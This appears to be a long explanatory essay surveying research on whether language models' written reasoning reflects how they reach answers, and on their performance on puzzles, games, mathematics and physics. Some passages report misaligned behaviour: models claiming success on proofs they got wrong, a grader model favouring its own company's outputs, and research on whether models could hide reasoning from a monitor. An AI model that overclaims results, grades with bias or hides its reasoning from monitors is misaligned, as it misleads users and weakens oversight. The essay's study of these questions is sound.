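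The network reached 100% accuracy when there was a row of dots between the list and the answer, but did badly without the dots, even after five times as much training. The researchers had in mind a solution in which the network uses the position of one dot to add the first pair of codes, the next dot for another pair and so on, then looks for a third code that completes any of the pairs. The network learned to use the dots only after training on examples with these sums written out pair by pair. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, did no better with dots than without them.

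Much larger models do gain from filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 short systems of equations and told them to answer without reasoning in words. DeepSeek V3 got 31% right when it answered immediately and 61% with meaningless filler after the question. The researchers also found that, for a question such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, the first number (74) tended to appear in the model's internal activity at early filler positions, the second (6) at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, it had usually retrieved both numbers but failed to add them.

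Someone reading the output would have seen only dots. To check that the model used its activity at the dots, the researchers copied only that activity from one question to another. On questions that added a number to a single fact, such as the age at which Mozart died, the model then gave the other question's answer in 13% of cases.

These experiments show that we can't conclude the meaning of a model's words helped just because the model does better when it writes before answering. But they don't show that the words in a normal chain of thought help no more than dots would.

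### What readers take from the steps

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which steps in a model's written reasoning depend on which earlier steps. Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote out their reasoning on 15 school arithmetic problems. The researchers deleted earlier sentences one at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its content changed, the later sentence depended on the deleted one.

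Eighty people with university degrees read a model's reasoning up to a chosen sentence and were asked which of four earlier sentences the model had depended on. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and the best score was 48%. A technical background made no difference. On half of the 50 questions, at least half of the people chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time.

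In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depended on an earlier remark, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," and not, as one might expect, on an earlier sentence restating the facts of the problem. Without the remark, the model started its next sentence differently.

The problem itself gives the 60 metres, so the model still had that information without the restatement. The test also counted any change in what the next sentence said, even if it would not have affected the answer, and the models solved all of these problems. The study is therefore good evidence that people misjudge how one sentence leads to the next, but weaker evidence that they misjudge which facts the conclusion depends on.

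### The text as stored state

*State over Tokens* suggests what the text does if it doesn't describe the model's reasoning. It compares the model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds while they solve a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval they can read the board and add one word. They would write down whatever they needed to continue and leave out most of the thinking that led to it. They might also use abbreviations that an onlooker would misread.

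A language model is in a similar position, because it produces one token at a time and starts each time from the text so far. If S is that text and M is the model's calculation, then

next S = S followed by M(S).

In computing, a process's state is the information it needs to continue. Levy and colleagues argue that the chain of thought is state in this sense, and that reading it as a report leads to two mistakes.

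Readers of a model's written reasoning may wrongly assume that it is complete. The Catalan numbers, for example, begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each one after the first comes from multiplying earlier ones in pairs and adding the results, so 42 is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. A program that writes the numbers in order needs the first five to get the sixth, but the rule doesn't appear in the list. Readers may also wrongly assume that the model uses symbols in the usual way. A program could add 10 to every number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would work just as well, but anyone who took the written numbers literally would misread them.

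This is how a text can be essential to an answer without explaining it. The whiteboard comparison doesn't fit the dot experiments, though, because a person who came back to a board covered in dots would learn nothing from it. A language model can use the internal results at earlier positions as well as the text, so extra dots give it more calculation to draw on.

The example of adding 10 shows only that a private code is possible. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on human language may push models to use words in their ordinary sense. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, provide some evidence for this. They took one model's reasoning on medical calculations, removed any statement of the answer, and gave it to other models to use instead of their own. Agreement between the models rose from 25% to 66%. The text must therefore carry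 information that other models can use, although some of the models are closely related. The shared reasoning also led models to agree on wrong answers, so reasoning can carry usable information and still contain mistakes.

Even an incomplete record can help someone check the work. For example, someone who knows the rule for Catalan numbers can test every entry in the list and find the first wrong one, whatever method the program used.

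### When the steps are more than decoration

The best reply to the sceptical experiments is that many of them used problems the model could solve without writing out steps. Suppose someone shuffles five cups. Tracking their order through a long series of rearrangements takes many operations in sequence, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Pfau and colleagues cite theoretical results that such a network cannot handle rearrangement problems of unlimited length without writing intermediate steps. Writing down the order of the cups along the way removes this limit, because the model can continue from what it wrote. Filler dots don't remove it, because they only let the network do more calculations in parallel.

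Brauer and colleagues found a matching difference inside DeepSeek V3. When the model wrote out its reasoning on the systems of equations, each intermediate value appeared in its internal activity directly before the model wrote it. When it wrote dots instead, the values were spread across the positions. Brauer and colleagues also cite Scott Emmons and colleagues, who argue that when a task requires a chain of thought, models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor unless they get significant help.

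A chain of thought is better evidence of how a model reached its answer when the model could not have reached that answer without it. A user can roughly test this by asking for the answer alone several times, each in a new conversation. If the model gives the same answer every time, it may not have needed the steps. This is a particular problem for appraisal, because a model can judge an argument weak or a diagnosis likely first and write the reasons afterward.

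The reasons a model gives may match the process that produced its answer. Anthropic's researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which other symptom to look for. It suggested visual disturbances and then gave preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as its reason. Internal features representing preeclampsia had been active before it answered, although the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder problem. The stated reason matched an important part of the process, but confirming this required an experiment on the model's internals.

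People misreport their reasons too. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers choosing between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the right but said they chose it for its quality, and almost all of them denied that position had mattered. Their mistake doesn't show that they understood nothing about stockings, and a false account of carrying the one likewise doesn't show that Claude can't add. The comparison supports the case that models understand, but it gives no reason to trust their explanations. Doctors and engineers also have to justify their decisions with tests and records that others can check.

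Another reply is that much of the evidence comes from small or open models. The maze and puzzle networks are far smaller than commercial systems and did only one task. This reply is weaker against the step experiments, which included some of the largest open models, and against the experiments on leading commercial models. But according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. Outside researchers therefore can't run most of these tests on those models, and users who want to check the reasoning may be reading a summary.

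## General methods or surface shortcuts

A model's written steps don't reliably show how it solved a problem, but researchers can learn more about its method by changing the problem. A shortcut relies on a surface regularity in a test to get right answers without the method the test is meant to measure. It fails once that regularity is gone, while a general method keeps working when the numbers grow or the names change.

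### Apple's puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and 15 take 32,767, but the procedure is the same.

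In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends of a row. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the model restacks blocks. The researchers could make each puzzle harder without changing its rules, and a simulator checked every move. They distrusted ordinary mathematics tests, partly because models did worse on the 2025 edition of a competition than on the 2024 edition, although people did better. That suggests the training data included the older questions.

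Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost nothing once the puzzles passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point the models also started to write less reasoning, although they were far below their length limits. When the prompt included the solution procedure, so that a model only had to follow it, accuracy collapsed at about the same size.

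Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web. This is the best evidence in the paper for something like Kambhampati's approximate retrieval, because familiarity seems to have mattered more than solution length.

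### Output limits, impossible puzzles and slips

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Claude Opus mostly wrote and Lawsen published. It pointed out that the models had scored zero on some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution, because a boat for three can't bring more than five pairs across. Apple's researchers have since dropped those cases, and note that most models had already failed at three pairs.

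Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle. The model reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is easy because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, which keeps everyone with their own agent. This takes 197 crossings but almost no planning. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, whether a model succeeds or fails.

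Lawsen's other objection was that long solutions don't fit into a model's output. At about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks but not for 13. Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before that limit, and suggested that models ended their answers early to keep them short. In one replication a model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But Shojaee and colleagues found that models usually made an illegal or wrong move at around move 40 of the 255 needed for 8 disks, which saving space doesn't explain. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around 8 disks.

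A better explanation for much of the collapse is that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution is p raised to the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions if 99% of moves are right | If 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
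| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A model that has learned the procedure but slips once in a hundred moves would seem to collapse at about the same puzzle size as the models Apple tested. Cutting the error rate tenfold would raise that size by about three disks. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, otherwise sides with Apple but concedes that many people also get 8 disks wrong.

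Slips at a steady rate don't explain everything, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks, but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Someone following the same procedure should get about equally far in both, so the model was doing something less uniform than the textbook procedure. The researchers also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and it collapsed slightly earlier.

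Lawsen then asked several models to solve the 15-disk puzzle by writing a program instead of listing the moves, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, which is hard to dispute because so many programming courses use the puzzle. A more informative test would ask for a program that solves a problem whose solution is less widely published.

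### Do newer models still collapse?

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have this problem, and that it would be interesting to revisit the Apple results. There seems to be no published rerun of Apple's own puzzles on those models, but several studies have done something similar.

The study closest in design is *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, by Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026). They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Sudoku. Accuracy was high on small puzzles, then often fell by more than 50% beyond some size. They argue that accuracy would decline gradually if a model had a real method, so a sudden drop points to pattern matching. But under the formula behind the table above, which comes from the same paper, a sound method with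 occasional slips also produces a sudden drop. The tested models are also older than GPT-5.5.

Results on planning problems are very different. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds, such as delivering packages by truck or restacking up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The researchers also replaced all the meaningful names, such as "drive", with random strings. This removes familiar words that a model might rely on but keeps the structure of the problem intact.

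| | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 depended entirely on the names, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly needed them. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem despite the random strings, so earlier exposure may have helped with those. But on the four kinds it never recognised, it solved only 7 fewer problems than with the original names, out of 141. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to keep track of a long sequence. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task models could carry out in one go, and found 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and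 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since models from the same year differ 18-fold, the limit is probably not built into this kind of model.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) is the only one of these studies to test models newer than GPT-5.5. "OOD" means out of distribution, or unlike the training data. The task uses a hidden rule made of many terms. Each term is a set of three switches out of twelve, and it flips the output when it is active and all three are on. The model gets the terms found so far, plus 32 examples with their outputs, and has to find the next term. For example, if a known term covers switches 1, 2 and 5, those switches are on, the output is 1, and no other known term applies, then the known term accounts for the 1 and the missing term did nothing in that example. After checking every example this way, the model looks for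 the three switches that explain what the known terms don't. There are 220 possible sets, so a random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Sol, running code | Opus, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

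Bubeck may well be right about the Tower of Hanoi, but a newer model's accuracy can evidently still fall from perfect to near chance as a problem gets longer. With 127 known terms and 32 examples, there are 4,064 combinations to check, and one mistake can rule out the right answer. So the failure looks like the slips in the Hanoi table.

The results with code are more informative about understanding. The same models wrote programs that performed the task almost perfectly, and a program has to specify the full method for any number of terms. Shojaee and colleagues object to tools in such tests, comparing a model that uses them to a student who uses software in an integration exam. But they also say that tools become valuable when the code isn't already known and the model has to work it out. The randomly generated rules in this task come much closer to meeting that condition than the Tower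 of Hanoi does. The models seem to have had a general method that they couldn't carry out reliably at length without help.

### Small models outside their training data

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what commercial models were trained on, so it is hard to tell when a problem is new to them. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, a 2025 study from Arizona State University, avoids this difficulty by training small language models from scratch in an artificial environment. The researchers then changed the task, the length of the problem or the format of the question. They found that step-by-step reasoning worked on problems similar to the training data but became "a brittle mirage" on problems that were less similar.

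For example, a network might learn to move each letter of a four-letter word one place along the alphabet, so that COLD becomes DPME. Moving letters by two places would then be a new task, a five-letter word would be a new length, and putting the instruction after the word would be a new format. A child who understood the exercise would have little trouble with the new length or format.

The child, though, has already met words of many lengths and instructions in many orders. The network was trained only on its exercises, which don't indicate which features matter. The experiment is good evidence that fluent steps can come from a narrow habit, but much weaker evidence about how far a model generalises after training on a large part of the internet. Even the small network that learned clock arithmetic only had to handle new sums on the same 113-hour clock, so there was no reason for it to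 learn about a 114-hour clock.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute looked for shortcuts in how AI models solve visual analogy puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The group asked models to state the rule as well as give the answer. Quanta Magazine reports that the models did extremely well while using "surface-level 'shortcuts'".

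Suppose that in every example the largest shape stays and the others disappear. If a model receives the grids as numbers, with a digit for each colour, it might use a different rule because the shape that stays also always has the highest digit. If that is true of the test grid too, the model gives the right answer. Its stated rule, "keep the shape with the highest number", shows that it did not find the intended one. Colour codes are arbitrary, so its rule would fail if someone renumbered the colours. Another model might state the right rule but fill in a few squares wrongly. Marking only the answers would give the first model too much credit and the second too little.

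This method has the same problem as the research on chains of thought, because the rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer. A model could use the size of the shapes and then describe the colours. A stronger test is a new puzzle in which the largest shape has a low digit, so the two rules give different answers. Researchers have altered medical exam questions with the same aim.

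*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports that models respond to how a problem looks instead of what it requires. Its experiment gave riddles to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but all of them answered without extended reasoning. The result therefore describes their first reactions, and people's first reactions to riddles are often wrong too.

Newer models have almost solved the best-known collections of grid puzzles. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95% on ARC-AGI-2. Shortcuts that work only some of the time are unlikely to produce scores this high, but a shortcut that happened to fit nearly every puzzle would produce the same results.

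### Othello boards and planetary orbits

Another approach is to look inside the network for a world model, an internal representation of how the things described are arranged and behave. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the small Othello network mentioned earlier on lists of moves, and it learned to predict legal ones. In Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board, and a list of moves doesn't state those colours.

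The researchers trained a second, much smaller program to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the network's internal activity, and the program was usually right. To test whether the network used this information, they changed the activity to represent a board with one disc flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. A table of common openings couldn't do that, particularly for boards that never occur in real play.

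Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on planetary orbits. Their network learned from simulated orbits and predicted a planet's next positions well. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on the planet, and looked for a formula that matched its output. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them, so a star pulls a planet a quarter as strongly at twice the distance. The formulas they found made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

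The two results are compatible, because each network apparently learned little more than it needed to make its predictions. A network can't reliably predict legal Othello moves without keeping track of the discs, so training led it to track them. An orbit is a smooth closed curve, so anyone who has seen enough of it can predict the rest without any idea of force, as Ptolemy did. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Hinton and Sutskever's argument, that good prediction must uncover the causes behind the data. It does support a weaker reading, that learning to predict uncovers structure when no simpler method predicts well enough.

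Both networks were small, and each did one job. A large language model has trained on physics textbooks and can state Newton's law, so the orbit result doesn't mean it would fail the same question.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that come without rules or a stated goal. An agent has to experiment to learn what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then plan. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the games, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. Every leading model scored below 1% when the foundation launched the test in March 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%.

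ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the next models failed. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a false theory and act on it. In one game it mistook the display for a timer or progress bar and clicked around on that assumption. In another it passed a short first level with an incomplete idea of how the game worked, much like getting a right answer with a wrong rule. GPT-5.5 had the opposite weakness. It correctly identified a mirror effect, but then considered whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong and never acted on the right idea.

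In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% using an adapter, which connects the model to the games, with OpenAI's own way of managing memory. With ARC Prize's standard software, which is the same for every company's models, it scored 62.7%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which was achieved with the standard software. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

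TNW's headline goes too far, however. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard software lets a model keep only the notes it writes down. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. As described, the adapter doesn't tell the model how to play. The 37-point difference mostly reflects how much worse Astra does when it has to rely on its notes. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

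The number of actions Astra took matters more for the shortcut argument than its score, because a system that tried moves at random until something worked would need far more moves than a person. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency in actions to remain a difference between people and machines. Astra's notes also contained something close to a written world model, with positions, the rules by which objects moved, and plans in a compact notation it had made up for the game.

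This is very hard to explain as shortcuts learned in training, because the model had to find out how each game worked while playing it. A defender of approximate retrieval could still point out that developers had six months to train on games of the same general kind. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that newer models probably extend their range through more examples and clever reward signals, mostly without learning the underlying procedure. But if enough varied practice lets a model work out an unfamiliar game faster than most people, the model has learned something general, even if it learned from examples.

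ARC Prize itself doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The games also respond to every action, so an agent with a false theory soon gets a result it didn't predict and can try another theory. A model that misreads a contract gets no such feedback while writing its analysis, and the person who asked for it may not discover the mistake for years.

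## Mathematics and physics, where answers can be checked

Unlike an analysis of a contract, a mathematical proof is either right or wrong, and an expert or a computer can usually tell which. Language models have also improved most visibly in mathematics. In early 2025, most of the proofs they wrote for hard problems were fluent but wrong. By late 2026, they had helped settle several of the field's most famous open problems.

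### Marking whole proofs

Many mathematics tests mark only the final answer, which a model can get right through bad reasoning. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues marked full proofs instead. They used the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, a contest for high-school students, and began testing within hours of the problems' release. Each of eleven reasoning models tried every problem four times. Two judges with olympiad experience marked every solution out of 7, so a perfect total was 42.

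| Model | Average total out of 42 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 |
| The other seven models | 0.9 to 2.0 |

The top four models earned most of their points on the two easiest problems. Only one of the 168 solutions written by the other seven models got full marks. Yet on contests that require only a numerical answer, leading models already did about as well as the best human competitors.

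The judges noted the first serious error in each failed proof, and most often it was a flaw in the logic. Claude 3.7, for instance, proved a statement for one case and then asserted it for all cases. Some models relied on assumptions they had not proved, or tried the same hopeless strategy four times. o3-mini often called a crucial step "trivial" and skipped it. Several models checked a few small numbers and claimed that the pattern would continue, the same error as in the bogus proof about n² + n + 41. Their algebra was mostly sound. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was stuck, it cited theorems that the judges could not find.

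A model called QwQ correctly worked out that every even number was a solution to the fifth problem, then gave its final answer as 2. This odd failure seems to come from training by reward, which needs a clearly marked final answer.

In early 2025, the models judged proofs about as poorly as they wrote them. Students who fail an olympiad problem usually know it, but the models almost always claimed success. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 said it could not produce a rigorous proof. Petrov and colleagues also gave three models a marking scheme and a correct solution and asked them to grade the proofs. o3-mini gave QwQ's work 23.8 points, while the human judges had given it 1.2. o4-mini's marks were closer to the judges' but favoured answers from OpenAI models.

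### Olympiad gold and the first open problems

Four months after the US contest, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). In 2024 the company had needed a specialised system, AlphaProof, to solve four. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, after training on about 80 million statements. Deep Think was a general-purpose reasoning model that could cite known theorems as a mathematician does. The failures at the US contest were evidently not due to a fixed limit of such models.

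Open problems are a harder test than Olympiad problems, which have known solutions. Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reported in February that AI tools had helped solve around 100 of the 1,179 problems left by Paul Erdős. Much of the early progress was a "souped-up literature search", in which ChatGPT found existing solutions to similar problems. In at least two cases, it constructed an original proof.

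The unit distance result followed in May. Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points in a plane. Four points, placed as two equilateral triangles that share a side, give five such pairs. In 1946 he conjectured that for large numbers of points, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI's model found arrangements in which it grows faster than he conjectured. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that within a week, human researchers had adapted the model's technique to disprove another major conjecture, which the mathematician Trefor Bazett identifies in *A new ‘golden age’ of mathematics may be dawning* as the sum-product conjecture.

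### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it by computer. According to the paper, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer.

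The conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around a point. Where it isn't zero, nearby points have different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points have the same output, however far apart they are. With one number in and one out, this is easy to prove, because a curve with constant slope is a straight line.

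The counterexample takes three numbers x, y and z. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0). The shortest of its three formulas is

2x − 3x²y − x³z,

which at the second point gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, as it should.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture takes minutes to check but would be very hard to find by chance. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao counts roughly 1,300 coefficients in the determinant that must all be zero. A general polynomial of the right degree has 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao concludes that brute force was highly unlikely to find the map.

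Mathematicians have since worked out a reason for it, which Tao explains with as few "miracles" as possible. The idea is to multiply a linear expression by a quadratic one. The product (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can come from t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3, each multiplied by a different quadratic, so three different inputs have the same output. If the roots of the product move slightly, from 1, 2 and 3 to 1.01, 2.02 and 2.97, it is still obvious which one came from the linear expression. Once the scale of the two factors is fixed, nearby inputs therefore never have the same output. The conjecture said that different inputs could not share an output if nearby inputs never did.

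The remaining step is to find a slice of these inputs that amounts to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify by calculation that one kind of slice works, but has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why.

In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the AI supplied no explanation for its map, and they try to account for parts of the formula after the fact. Fable may have found the trick with factors and left it out, or it may have reached the formulas some other way. The counterexample is correct either way, so its correctness doesn't show how the model found it.

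### Hundreds of papers and the Riemann hypothesis

In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes rumours about where the proof came from. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, an academic working with an Anthropic researcher suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. The proof is much weaker evidence of understanding if its main idea was in material the model had seen.

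On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave one unreleased model about 4,000 problems to try, and the model wrote the manuscripts, mostly from a single prompt per problem. The average solution took the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models.

*OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied code that lets a computer check the solution for 127 of the 372 problems. Mowshowitz notes that the company has since withdrawn three manuscripts, all from the group without such code. That is very few out of 722 papers, but many of the papers run to over 100 pages, and mathematicians may need years to work through them.

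The October release included a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and the full hypothesis was proved in November. It dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, which is 130 more than the actual count of 78,498. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which is 1,000 for a million. No amount of checking individual cases can prove this. Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, though Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes progress on a related question during the attempt.

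Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November. He had found it with an internal version of Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified the proof a day later, after running several independent checkers. They also certified that it proved the right statement, which matters because a flawless proof of a slightly different claim would also pass the checkers.

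*Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project toward a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his own command of the mathematics. Oxford mathematician James Maynard called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human fully understood it. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that Brian Conrad criticised Alpöge for releasing a proof he did not fully understand himself, while Steven Strogatz credited Alpöge's guidance.

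Within two weeks the proof had become much easier to follow. Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut it to about 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the argument in 15 steps. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* says the central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000 in size can only be 0. On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page version, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

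These systems have produced proofs as well as counterexamples, for which a lucky formula might be enough. The unit distance and Jacobian results were counterexamples, but the two Riemann results are proofs, and the October papers also include a proof of the 3D Kakeya maximal conjecture. Hong Wang won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July for work on a closely related problem, according to Hindustan Times.

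### Unpublished calculations in physics

Famous problems attract enormous effort, so results on them are weak evidence of a model's everyday reliability. To test that reliability, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. The researchers call them "turn-the-crank" problems. None was an important open question, and an expert in the right area would typically need about a day or less to solve one. Each had a numerical answer that nobody could guess. The researchers ran every system once with web search and once without.

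| Model | Correct out of 50, with web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's score was lower at first. When the researchers took its apparent mistakes back to the specialists, several turned out to be subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and Astra had been right. A model that was repeating answers it had seen could hardly have done this. This check would miss any case where Astra and the specialist made the same mistake, but there are unlikely to be many because the answers are so hard to guess.

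The scores without web search show how much the models have memorised. Models solved one problem offline even though a person could not interpret its notation without the paper it came from. The models therefore rely heavily on recall, and some of their errors come from doing little else. In one problem, the specialist took a published calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime and asked for the four-dimensional case. Gemini and GLM used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra adapted them correctly. Opus made a similar mistake on another problem, taking its starting data from a paper although the question specified different data.

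Astra's errors were different. Without web search, it wrongly judged two solvable problems to be impossible. With web search, it missed only one problem, which no model solved. That problem required working backward from a curve to an equation that would produce it. It also involved some wordplay, so it may have tested the ability to guess the questioner's intentions more than physics.

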